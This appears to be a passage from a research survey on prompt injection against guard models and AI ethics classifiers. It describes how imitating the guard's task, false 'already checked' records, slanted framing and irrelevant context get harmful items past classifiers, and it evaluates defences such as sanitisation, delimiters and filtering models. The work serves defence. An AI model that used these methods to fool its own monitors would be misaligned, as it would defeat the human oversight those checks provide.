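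The case is weaker for some of the other guards. ShieldGemma cleared 84.3% of flagged items when the imitation contained a harmful passage and 83.3% when it contained a harmless one, so it can't have been judging the passage. The imitation seems to have disrupted its classification in some more general way. Llama Guard 3 cleared 41.2% of flagged items after Kanwat added harmless text that imitated nothing, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral, so part of its failure is unrelated to the task format.

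The explanation fits gpt-oss-safeguard better. In a separate check with 30 requests, the model cleared 93% when the added text was an imitation with a harmless passage, and none when the passage was harmful. It cleared 20% when the added text was a plain order, more than in the main benchmark, although with so few requests the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 37%. Kanwat also got Llama Guard 4 to clear all 29 requests it had flagged, but could not rule out that the added text had broken the model's input format.

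A warning to ignore embedded orders is a reasonable defence against persuasion, but it does not help if the guard is judging the wrong text, and such a warning made no difference in Kanwat's test. An ethics classifier that receives a CV alongside a proposed action would fail in the equivalent way if it gave a sensible verdict on some other, harmless action. The hospital's log would show an approval, and the classifier's reasons might be good ones for the action it had judged. No published test covers this case. In Kanwat's experiments, the harmful request and the imitation arrived together as one piece of content, whereas an applicant controls the CV but not the description of the action.

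All five guards are small and openly available, and the larger commercial models that an operator might use as judges may behave differently. Kanwat measured only whether attacks got past the guard, not whether a second model would then have acted on the request, so the bypass rates are an upper limit on actual harm. The tests also did not include tool results or retrieved documents, through which hostile text would usually reach an agent.

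### Larger models and harder judgements

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) included larger models. They gave the same texts to eight systems, with 100 cases for most conditions. Five were general-purpose models acting as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM. Two were small purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for the answers to questions the operator has set, and writes no text.

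Orders and simple excuses failed here too. On requests for harmful content, they reversed at most 6% of the blocks by any of the six larger judges. The general-purpose judges changed about as many verdicts, between 4.8% and 8.6%, when given the same unaltered request again. Jev changed only 1%. A small bypass rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the judge's verdict changes when a request is repeated.

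A sentence that recast the request as something milder worked much better. With it, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had blocked and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54%, compared with 15% to 28% for the GLM models and 9% for Jev. Li and colleagues point out that these verdicts may be correct, since a request for a general explanation is less harmful than a request for instructions. Whether harm follows depends on what the assistant then writes, which they did not measure.

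An ethics classifier would face the same ambiguity. Suppose a CV leads the agent to describe its proposal as a provisional offer, with the register check to follow. If the hospital will make the offer on those terms, the classifier should take them into account. Otherwise, the classifier has approved an action that nobody will carry out, and the hospital may carry out a different one.

Li and colleagues added false records stating that an earlier check had already passed the content, and the effect depended on the task. Jev still blocked every request for harmful content that it had blocked without the records. But with phishing e-mails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, it cleared 19% to 29% of those it had flagged. Given the strongest version of the records, GPT-6 Astra cleared 33%, GPT-5.6 Sol 28% and the GLM models 8% to 11%. Kanwat had tried similar false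 records on Shieldstral, which cleared 6% to 19% of harmful requests.

Claims that merely invoked somebody's authority cleared only 3% to 5% of the phishing e-mails that Jev had flagged. But in Akdemir and Levy's CV experiments, a false claim of executive approval was the most successful text. The models and tasks differ too much to say which finding would hold for an ethics classifier, so an operator would need to test both kinds of claim on the actual system.

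One sentence about the e-mail's purpose made Llama Guard 3, a purpose-built guard, miss 62% of the phishing it had caught, the highest rate in the study. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and it raised the detection rate of Prompt Guard 2, which looks for injections, from 66% to 100%. Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 probably reacted in opposite ways because their developers had trained them to recognise different things.

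Li and colleagues think that these judges resist injected text better when they can check a clear rule than when they must make an overall judgement. Screening a request means looking for a listed hazard, whereas phishing has no single sign, so a judge must weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. Judging moral permissibility is clearly more like detecting phishing, so ethics classifiers may also be easier to sway. But the pattern rests on one judgement task and one collection of e-mails. Jev had initially flagged only 62 of the 100 phishing e-mails, so the 95% interval around its 29% runs from 18% to 40%.

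Li and colleagues also checked whether Jev was confident when it went wrong. The recasting sentence softened its verdict on 19 of 79 flagged requests, and 7 of those passed. Jev's confidence was low on all 7, so an operator who sends uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught them. This gives some support for human review as a backstop, but the result covers only one attack on one model. A model that resists orders may still be swayed by argument. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) found in *Same Facts, Different Decision* that outside comments that add no facts can sway models of Jev's type.

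### Verdicts change when nobody is attacking

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to a model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied how such documents affect a guard that also sees them. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted to act as guards. They added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries, without changing what the user was asking for.

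Their measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the documents are present:

flip rate = (number of items whose verdict changes) / (number of items).

When the guards judged the query, 10.9% of verdicts flipped on average, ranging from 3% for the most consistent guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. When the guards judged a chatbot's reply to the query, 8.4% flipped.

A flip can correct a mistake, so the direction matters. All the queries were harmful, so any flip from "unsafe" to "safe" was an error. On average, 72% of the flips on queries were in that direction, and for Llama Guard 4 about 90% were. The replies had no existing labels, so She and colleagues checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

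With 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of verdicts flipped. Only a third of those flips were for the worse, and most corrected a guard that had wrongly blocked the query. The two results suggest that encyclopaedic text makes a guard more likely to answer "safe" whether or not the query is harmful, so the guard looks more accurate on harmless queries and less accurate on harmful ones.

A single document caused most of the instability, and adding more had little further effect. Random documents changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for some guards and more for others. Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason at length reduced its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on replies.

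An honest CV could also affect an ethics classifier's verdict. A page of ordinary employment history might make an improper job offer look more routine, even if the applicant didn't intend that. If a hostile CV changes a verdict, part of the change may come from having any CV in the prompt, so a fair test of the attack needs a control with a harmless CV of similar length. In Kanwat's results for Llama Guard 3, harmless text alone cleared 41.2% of flagged items, so this effect can be large.

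Some judges are less sensitive. When Li and colleagues padded harmful requests with long passages of harmless text, Jev and the general-purpose judges each let through at most 5%. The researchers also planned to compare borderline requests with clear-cut ones, but their method for separating the two groups failed, so the result is only weak evidence about borderline requests, where extra text is most likely to matter.

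### Familiar prompts and new ones

These studies mostly measured miss rates on public collections of harmful prompts. Guards may do worse on unpublished prompts, because developers can train on public collections, deliberately or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a plausible professional setting.

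Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These gaps partly reflect how Young assembled the two sets. The public set had about 500 harmless conversations, which most guards handle well, while the new set had only ten harmless prompts. A guard that approves nearly everything would therefore score far better on the public set, even if it were equally bad at spotting harm in both.

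Young's other figures allow an estimate of the size of this effect. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.2% of all harmless prompts. If that rate held in both sets, it caught about 91% of the harmful prompts in the public set and about 30% in the new one, so its ability to detect harm did decline. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the same calculation gives about 22% and 19%. Its reported accuracy fell by 26 points, but its ability to detect harm was poor in both sets and hardly changed.

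Qwen3Guard may have declined because it had learned the public prompts or their style, or because the new prompts were harder, since Young wrote them to be subtle. Young says the study cannot prove that the training data was contaminated. In either case, a guard's score on a public benchmark is a poor guide to how it will handle a carefully worded document.

Young also found that some guards answered the request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety guard did this in 13.6% of its responses. Granite Guardian 3.2 did it in 11.1%, even though its accuracy fell less on new prompts than any other guard's. Young identified these cases automatically, by looking for long conversational replies, and checked only a sample by hand. Such a failure counts as prompt injection even when the text contains no instructions to the guard.

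Some failures happen because the guard does not detect the hostile text or never receives it. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett and colleagues, 2025), which Kanwat cites, showed that altered text can evade prompt injection detectors. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a guard that processes less text at a time than the main model can pass a document that the main model will then act on.

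### Text can also cause a false block

Added text can also push a verdict towards "unsafe". When Li and colleagues added a reassuring sentence to harmless requests, the share that the GLM judges did not pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The rates for Jev and the two GPT models stayed within their normal variation.

Outside the laboratory, people have already tried to exploit refusals. *GuardBreaker* (WeLiveSecurity, 2026), an article from the security company ESET, describes a malicious script with text apparently meant to make an AI analyst refuse to examine the rest.

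The effect of a refusal depends on the software around the model. If the software treats a missing verdict as approval, making the model refuse is another way to get something through. If it treats a missing verdict as a block, a hostile document can stop a legitimate action. An applicant has no reason to block their own job offer, but the hospital's agent also reads documents written by other people. A former employer with a grudge could put text in a reference that makes the classifier reject a proper offer.

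False blocks also take up reviewers' time. Suppose the hospital's classifier checks 1,000 harmless actions a week and a staff member reviews every block. If the false positive rate rises from 10% to 25%, about what happened to the GLM judges, the reviewer must read 250 harmless cases a week instead of 100. An attacker who causes this has not changed the verdict on any harmful action, but the harmful actions the classifier blocks now wait in a much longer queue.

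## How easily does irrelevant or slanted text change a moral verdict?

A document can change a model's moral verdict without containing an instruction or a false claim. Trivial edits seldom do this, but telling the same events differently or asking the question another way changes verdicts much more often.

Suppose the nurse's CV describes the register check as a slow formality that has already lost the applicant two jobs. This may all be true, and an injection detector would find nothing. But if the agent repeats that description when it proposes skipping the check, the ethics classifier judges an account of bureaucratic delay in which the missing safeguard is a minor detail.

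### Noise, framing and manipulation

Noise is variation in verdicts that is unrelated to the merits of the case. A model may give a different answer when it is given the same text again, or after an edit that shouldn't matter. Framing is the effect of telling the same facts in a different way, whether or not the writer intends it. It becomes manipulation when someone chooses the wording to get a particular verdict.

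Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict reduces random error. If a classifier errs at random in 10% of runs, a majority vote over three independent runs errs in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Voting does little against framing, because the slanted text is present in all three runs. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model on its own moral arguments made its verdicts steadier when the answer options changed order, but the model also accepted the user's framing more often, in 7.5% of cases compared with 5.2% before.

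### The same dilemma told differently

The most detailed measurements come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways, under instructions not to change the conflict. Four other models then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. The researchers compared the 129,156 verdicts on altered posts with each model's majority verdict over three runs on the original.

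Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits rewrote the post as a third-person story or as a first-person account without the forum's slang. Persuasion edits inserted a sentence about how the narrator or other people saw the matter. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the verdict. The last column gives the share of original posts on which the model's three runs disagreed.

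| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface changes as noise, which is roughly right, but trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own. The self-disagreement column counts any split among three runs, while the other columns compare a single run with the majority. A single repeat of the original post would therefore deviate less often than the self-disagreement rate. For GPT-4.1, the surface rate is nearly double the self-disagreement rate even without correcting for this difference.

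The rate of verdict changes in the point-of-view test is well above noise for every model, but narration may not explain most of it. The rewritten posts also came with a differently worded question and neutral answer labels instead of the forum's slang. The first-person version changed 21.3% of verdicts, even though the original posts were already in the first person, and the third-person version changed 27.3%. Much of the effect could therefore come from the new question and labels. This matters for security because an applicant controls only the narration, not the question, which the operator writes.

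A yes-or-no classifier would also show fewer of these changes. Only 55% of the point-of-view flips, or about 13% of all point-of-view verdicts, moved the narrator between blamed and cleared. Three in five of these reversals went against the narrator. The other flips shifted blame without changing whether the narrator was blamed or cleared.

### Changing only the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the prompt while holding the text fixed, in a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts. On the original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message changed 22.5%, with rates from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. Over the whole sample, verdicts from the three structured formats matched one another only 67.6% of the time.

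When the models received a post with no instructions, more than half of the verdicts changed. The models often gave advice without judging anyone, and the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model sorted these free-form answers into categories, which makes the exact figures less reliable, but sorting errors would not easily explain such a large drop.

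The paper concludes that the format of the question matters more than the content of the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers balanced the 1,200 posts across four kinds of verdict, which made the unstable kinds far more common than they are in the full collection. Even so, an operator who tests a classifier with one prompt and deploys it with another doesn't know how the deployed version behaves.

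Letting models reason at length helped little. Extended thinking raised agreement across the three formats by 1.4 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did 2.7 points better than its standard one.

### Why self-justification often backfired

Three of the persuasion edits were meant to increase blame on the narrator by having the narrator express guilt, report other people's disapproval, or admit to having behaved this way before. The other three were meant to reduce blame by having the narrator insist on being right, report other people's support, or say that the other party had a history of bad behaviour.

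These edits changed verdicts only slightly more often than noise would, but the changes were directional. Reported disapproval had the largest effect, moving verdicts 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator. Insisting on being right also increased blame, by 1.9 points, the opposite of its intended effect.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models judge credibility by a rule of thumb, treating self-criticism as honest disclosure and self-defence as suspect. A simpler explanation for some cases is that the rewriting instructions required Gemini to remove or replace anything that contradicted the new sentence, so a confident claim sometimes replaced an expression of regret.

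One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. In the original, he ended by asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When a claim of innocence replaced the question, three of the four blamed him. But somebody who has stopped doubting his own conduct may deserve a little more blame, so the second verdict may not have been a mistake. An admission of past behaviour may also justify a different verdict, because it is evidence as well as rhetoric.

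An operator shouldn't rely on self-justification backfiring, because the edits were generic sentences that nobody had refined and the result is an average over thousands of unrelated disputes.

### Passages with no bearing on the case

Shaw and colleagues tested material that should not affect a verdict. They used 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed anything extreme enough to excuse a person from ordinary duties, such as a death in the family.

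The reported shifts of 30% or more are changes in the probability of an answer, and the number of changed verdicts was not counted. Software acts on the verdict, which changes only when the probability crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier still blocks an action if the probability of "wrong" falls from 0.95 to 0.65, but allows it if the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48.

The table shows average probabilities from two of the three benchmarks. The "right action" columns come from 687 clear-cut choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The "wrong" columns come from 500 everyday situations in the Norm Bank, which the models had to classify as good, acceptable or wrong.

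| Model | Right action, no story | Right action, unpleasant story | "Wrong", no story | "Wrong", pleasant story | "Wrong", unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 47.4% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 33.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 34.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 47.5% | 75.4% |

In the clear-cut choices, only Llama's answers changed much. Its figure also fell to 75.1% after a neutral story, so most of the drop came from having any extra text in the prompt. Harmless Wikipedia passages similarly changed the verdicts of guardrail models.

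The Norm Bank results are far worse. Gemma could average 99.7% only by labelling nearly every situation as wrong, including many it would otherwise have labelled good or acceptable, so the verdicts themselves must have changed. GPT-4.1's average also rose by more than 30 points, even though it is a much more capable model than the other three.

These figures probably overstate what an applicant could achieve. In the Norm Bank test, the story was in the system prompt, where an operator's instructions normally go. In the clear-cut choices, it was next to the scenario in the user's message, which is closer to the position of a CV, and GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed. The two tests also used different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the story's position.

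The direction of the effect is also some comfort, because an applicant who wants an exception needs leniency, and pleasant stories made only Gemma and Qwen3 clearly more lenient on the Norm Bank situations. Unpleasant stories made every model harsher on them. But the direction varied from model to model on the third benchmark, 250 longer posts from the same Reddit forum, where unpleasant stories made Qwen3 more likely to clear the narrator. Images had weaker effects than text, although the researchers tried them only on small models.

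Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help, and the context's effect on Gemma and Llama grew. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that negative narratives made most of the models it tested less accurate on a set of moral questions.

### Ambiguous cases are the least stable

Ambiguity partly predicts which verdicts will change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 of the original posts to each model 15 times and measured how far its answers spread, using normalised entropy:

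NE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five), and *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. The score is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. A model that gives one verdict in 70% of runs and another in 30% scores about 0.4.

At a score of 0.4, the estimated chance that an edit would change the verdict was between 35% and 55%, depending on the model. At 0.05, where the model almost always gives the same verdict when rerun, it was between 15% and 25%. An operator could run a classifier several times and send cases with mixed verdicts to a person. That would catch some fragile cases but miss others, because a verdict that stays the same across runs can still change when somebody retells the story.

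How often a verdict changed also depended on whom it blamed. Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 8.9% of the time. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed much more often, though the paper gives the rate as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another.

Many of these dilemmas have no correct answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error and may reflect that reasonable people could disagree. This weakens the studies as evidence of incompetence, but it doesn't make the classifier safer, because requests for exceptions are often close calls and the person asking gains from any push in their favour.

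Ambiguity also can't fully explain this. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) looked separately at questions on which at least seven of nine models had initially agreed. On factual questions, nudges towards the right answer worked better than nudges towards the wrong one, but on moral questions the two worked about equally well, even where the models had agreed.

Models also abandon answers that are plainly correct. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and, whenever a model answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option. The models switched answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. A model that reaches a correct verdict can therefore still change it if the text contains a plausible argument against it.

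### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, and operators can now choose much stronger models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs. This is encouraging, but ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, and a neutral paraphrase is more like van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits than a slanted retelling.

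In Madur's results, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. On the other 21, which included torture to stop a bomb and editing the genes of embryos, agreement between models was close to chance.

Slanted wording still affects some newer models. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested four models on decisions about allocating medical care. With moralised wording, a patient's race changed GPT-5-mini's choice 92% of the time, up from 61%, and wealth changed it 94% of the time, up from 68%. The other three models shifted less. The effects on GPT-5-mini nearly disappeared when it made the judgements independently instead of in pairs, but DeepSeek V4 Flash shifted at least as much as it had in pairs, so a prompt format that steadies one model may not steady another.

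Neither Shaw and colleagues' passages nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits were chosen to produce a particular verdict. Both sets of figures are averages, but an applicant needs only one version that works.

### Clear rules and narrow questions

If verdicts are least stable where the case is open to judgement, a classifier should be more stable when it applies a clear rule to a narrow question. The hospital could ask whether the proposal leaves out a required check, instead of whether the offer is morally permissible. The applicant's hardship could sway a verdict on permissibility but has no bearing on whether a check is missing.

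The closest test comes from law. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case file about a car accident, with arguments from both sides, and asked which of two US states' laws should decide the damages. Half of the versions used a rule requiring the law of the place where the accident happened, while the others used a standard favouring the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. They also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

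GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro matched it. The 61 US federal judges in the original experiment gave that answer 52% of the time. Sympathy had no detectable effect on any of the eight models that Posner and Saran tested. In their earlier study, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o followed precedent in a simulated war-crimes appeal whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, but sympathy did influence the human judges.

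These results are better evidence for asking narrow questions than for using rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, as expected, but GPT-4.1 followed the standard every time and the rule never. Both versions asked the model to choose between two states, and the standard was meant to have a single right answer, so the experiment had no open moral question for comparison. The models also read both sides' arguments, whereas a CV presents only the applicant's side.

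Even a narrow question needs careful wording. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model can stay consistent when a statement is paraphrased but still change its moral stance depending on whether the statement is worded positively or negatively. The hospital could ask both whether the agent may skip the check and whether the agent must do it, and send the case to a person if the answers conflict.

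Narrow questions also leave the classifier exposed to false claims, such as a statement in a CV that the regulator has already confirmed the registration. For the register check, the hospital can avoid this by using ordinary software to search the hospital's own records. It would still need an open moral judgement for cases its rules don't cover. It could limit the risk by letting that judgement block an action but never override a failed check.

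## What can cleaning the input remove, and what gets through?

Cleaning a CV before a classifier reads it can remove text that people cannot see and many plain instructions, but not a false claim that reads like any other line of the CV. The more aggressive methods also damage honest text.

*PISanitizer* (2025), a paper on cleaning long documents, sets three goals for sanitisation. It should delete the injection (effectiveness), use little computation compared with running the main model (efficiency), and leave that model able to do its job (utility). Utility is difficult to check for an ethics classifier, because any detail in a document might matter to a moral verdict.

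### Cleaning up characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns numeric codes to characters, includes many characters that look alike on screen and some that are invisible. Normalising characters converts the look-alikes to one standard form and deletes the invisible ones. It takes little computation and leaves an ordinary CV almost unchanged. It mostly helps later checks, since a program searching for a phrase can miss it if somebody has swapped one letter for a look-alike. It doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary letters, like those in the hireEZ data.

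Operators can go further and remove or escape the characters that separate the parts of a prompt. Escaping replaces a character with a code that stands for it but has no special function. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that stripping a broad range of such characters made attacks succeed less often but also made the agents much less useful, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

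Kanwat tested three such measures on Shieldstral against the imitation of the guard's task that had got all 75 flagged requests past the guard. Escaping the brackets left the bypass rate at 88%, although Kanwat had predicted that it would solve the problem. Deleting the labels that the imitation copied left the rate at 91%, and enclosing the untrusted text in a fence with an unpredictable code left it at 93%.

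Escaping works in databases because a database recognises a command by exact characters. A language model can recognise a label from its wording, layout and context, so changing a few characters doesn't stop the label from working. David C describes the same difference between SQL injection and prompt injection.

### Comparing the page with its extracted text

hireEZ uses two detectors to find text that a program extracts but a reader never sees, and Zhang and colleagues describe both.

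The Hybrid Cascade Detector works in two stages. In the first, ordinary software inspects every piece of text in the file and applies four tests:

- whether the font is too small to read;
- whether the text's colour is too close to the background's;
- whether the area looks uniform once the page is displayed;
- whether the text leaves almost no visible ink.

For the colour test, the software treats each colour as a point with a red, a green and a blue value, and measures the distance between the two points:

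*d* = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²).

The colour distance between text and page is 0 for white text on white and about 442 for black text on white. A small distance makes the text suspicious. About 2% of CVs fail at least one of the four tests and go on to the second stage. There, GPT-5 reads only the suspicious excerpts and labels each one as an attempt at manipulation or an accident. One manipulation label is enough to flag the CV.

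The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer checks whole documents for hidden text. Software turns each page into an image and separately extracts all the text from the file. A model that handles both images and text then compares the two versions, lists any text that is missing from the images, and judges whether somebody hid it on purpose.

The comparison covers the 62,029 CVs for which both detectors gave a result. It leaves out some very long CVs because the analyser ran out of time on them. Zhang and colleagues then checked samples by hand. They counted a CV as a true case only if the text was in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence software.

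| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual analyser only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flagged CVs that are true cases. The cascade detector flagged 793 CVs. If all 517 in the top row are true cases, and so are 60% of the 276 in the next, its precision is

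(517 + 0.60 × 276) / 793 = 86.1%.

The same calculation gives 92.7% for the visual analyser. The cascade detector's false alarms came mostly from the design elements and template leftovers mentioned earlier. The analyser's false alarms often occurred because the model wrongly flagged visible text as missing from the page.

The evidence is much weaker for recall, the share of true cases that a detector finds. The two detectors together found about 724 true cases, of which the cascade detector caught 94% and the analyser 77%. These percentages are upper limits on recall, because there may be other cases that both detectors missed. If about 3% of passed CVs contained hidden text, the upper limit mentioned earlier, there would be about 1,800 more cases, and the cascade detector's recall would be only about 27%.

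Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running the cascade detector on all of their roughly 200,000 CVs at about $20, compared with $2,680 for the analyser.

Both detectors look for concealment, so they can catch a hidden list of skills as easily as a hidden instruction. An operator who only wants to clean the input could ignore intent and delete everything a reader cannot see. The classifier does not need the decorative lines or watermark fragments that this might also remove. But Zhang and colleagues measured detection, so their results do not show how much deleting hidden content would change a model's verdicts.

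### Pattern lists

A pattern list blocks or deletes text that matches known signs of an attack. David C advises caution with this approach because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

In Kanwat's test, the list flagged anything that looked like the labels or control markers in a guard's prompt, and the software passed everything else to Shieldstral. None of the imitations the list was built for got through, but 23.2% of the unseen forms did, compared with 75.0% when Shieldstral had no defence. All of these misses came from two kinds of imitation that the list did not cover. Kanwat points out that a longer list would catch both, so the 23.2% mainly measures how well the list's author guessed what attackers would write.

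Kanwat ran the list on 500 harmless texts with label-like structure, such as forms, FAQs and chat logs, and it flagged 54.8% of them. Shieldstral alone flagged 5.8%, and the two together blocked 58.6%. CVs also consist largely of headings, labelled fields and short lists, so a hospital that filtered them this way might block many honest applicants.

A gentler version uses the same patterns to split the text into segments. The guard scores each segment and the whole text, and the software keeps the highest "unsafe" score. This blocked only 9.8% of the harmless structured texts, but it missed about as many unseen forms as the list did (23.4%). It also requires running the guard once for every segment.

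Rules can also target particular claims. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitiser for agents that uses no language model. It removes text disguised as a message from the operator or user, and text from tools that tells the agent what to do. Another rule guards against data injection, which most sanitisers don't address, by replacing any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, together with the new account details. The hospital could write a similar rule to replace any statement in a CV that the regulator has confirmed the applicant's registration. Such a rule works only for lies that somebody anticipated. Another of *SPILLWAY*'s rules matches the wrapper that a benchmark puts around its injected text, which would help on that benchmark but not with real applicants.

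### Delimiters and marking

An operator can mark the untrusted text instead of deleting any of it, so that the model is less likely to take instructions from it. Delimiters are labels placed before and after the CV. Datamarking replaces every gap between words with a special symbol, which marks the source throughout the text. Encoding converts the CV into a code that the model must decode, so the applicant's words never appear in the prompt as normal text.

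Roy and colleagues tested all three, each with a warning that the CV is evidence and never a source of instructions. Overall, the models obeyed embedded instructions much less often with these measures, but one of the four kept complying even with datamarking. Roy and colleagues did not test attackers who knew which marking was in use.

Akdemir and Levy compared a wider range of set-ups at Indeed, varying which part of the prompt held the CV, whether tags marked it as untrusted, and what the model was told about manipulation. They also ran each set-up with an extra output field where the model had to report whether the CV contained an attempted injection. Each percentage below is the attack's success rate, measured as before, over 50 experiments (five models with ten inserted texts each).

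| Set-up | Normal output | With detection field |
|---|---|---|
| CV in the system message, no defence | 50% | 54% |
| CV in a user message, no defence | 52% | 34% |
| CV in a tool result, no defence | 54% | 34% |
| Tool result, tags only | 48% | 30% |
| Tool result, tags and a general warning about both | 30% | 14% |
| Tool result, tags and a notice beside the CV that it contains an attack | 12% | 12% |
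| User message, tags and the same notice beside the CV | 4% | 4% |

Tags alone made little difference, and the explanation that came with them mattered more. The detection field helped in most set-ups with weak defences, perhaps because it drew the model's attention to manipulation, but it made no difference in those with the strongest defences. The 4% in the last row comes from two of the ten inserted texts, which still worked on gpt-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, while none of the ten worked on the other four models.

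Resistance here means only that an inserted text did not cause a statistically significant drop in zeros, so a text could raise the score on a dozen of the 485 criteria and still count as a failure.

The notice in the best set-up also told the model that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation, whether or not this was true. Akdemir and Levy expected this to cause problems, but found that it affected only o4-mini, which sometimes refused to answer. They left the effect on the overall quality of the scores to future work. At the rates in the hireEZ data, the notice would be false for about 99 applicants in 100. The notice might also be a bigger problem for an ethics classifier than for a scoring tool, because a model told that an applicant is dishonest may judge a proposal in that applicant's favour more harshly.

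### Models that find and delete instructions

The most active line of research uses one model to clean the text for another. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model with no special training, prompted to check a document for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. Software then finds the copied passage in the document and deletes it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to remove injected instructions from documents. They argue that a filter should not delete every order, because many are harmless. In their example, an e-mail listing tasks for the week would lose its whole content. Their filter therefore receives the operator's instruction as well as the document. They trained it on texts paired with their cleaned versions, including some texts that contained no injection. The filter learned to delete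 orders unrelated to the task and copy out the rest of the text.

Wang and colleagues measured attack success on three benchmarks, using the strongest of several attacks on each. The filter cut average success from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced usefulness by 1.0%. *PromptArmor* cut average success to 5.9% and reduced usefulness by 4.1%. Sandwich prompting, which repeats the operator's instruction after the document, cut average success to 22.8%.

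*CommandSans* (2025) filters individual tokens. A classifier identifies the tokens that are part of an instruction to an AI system, and software deletes only those. The paper reports that this cut the success rate of attacks on leading models by a factor of 7 to 19 across five benchmarks, with little loss of usefulness. A 40% success rate, for example, would fall to between about 2% and 6%.

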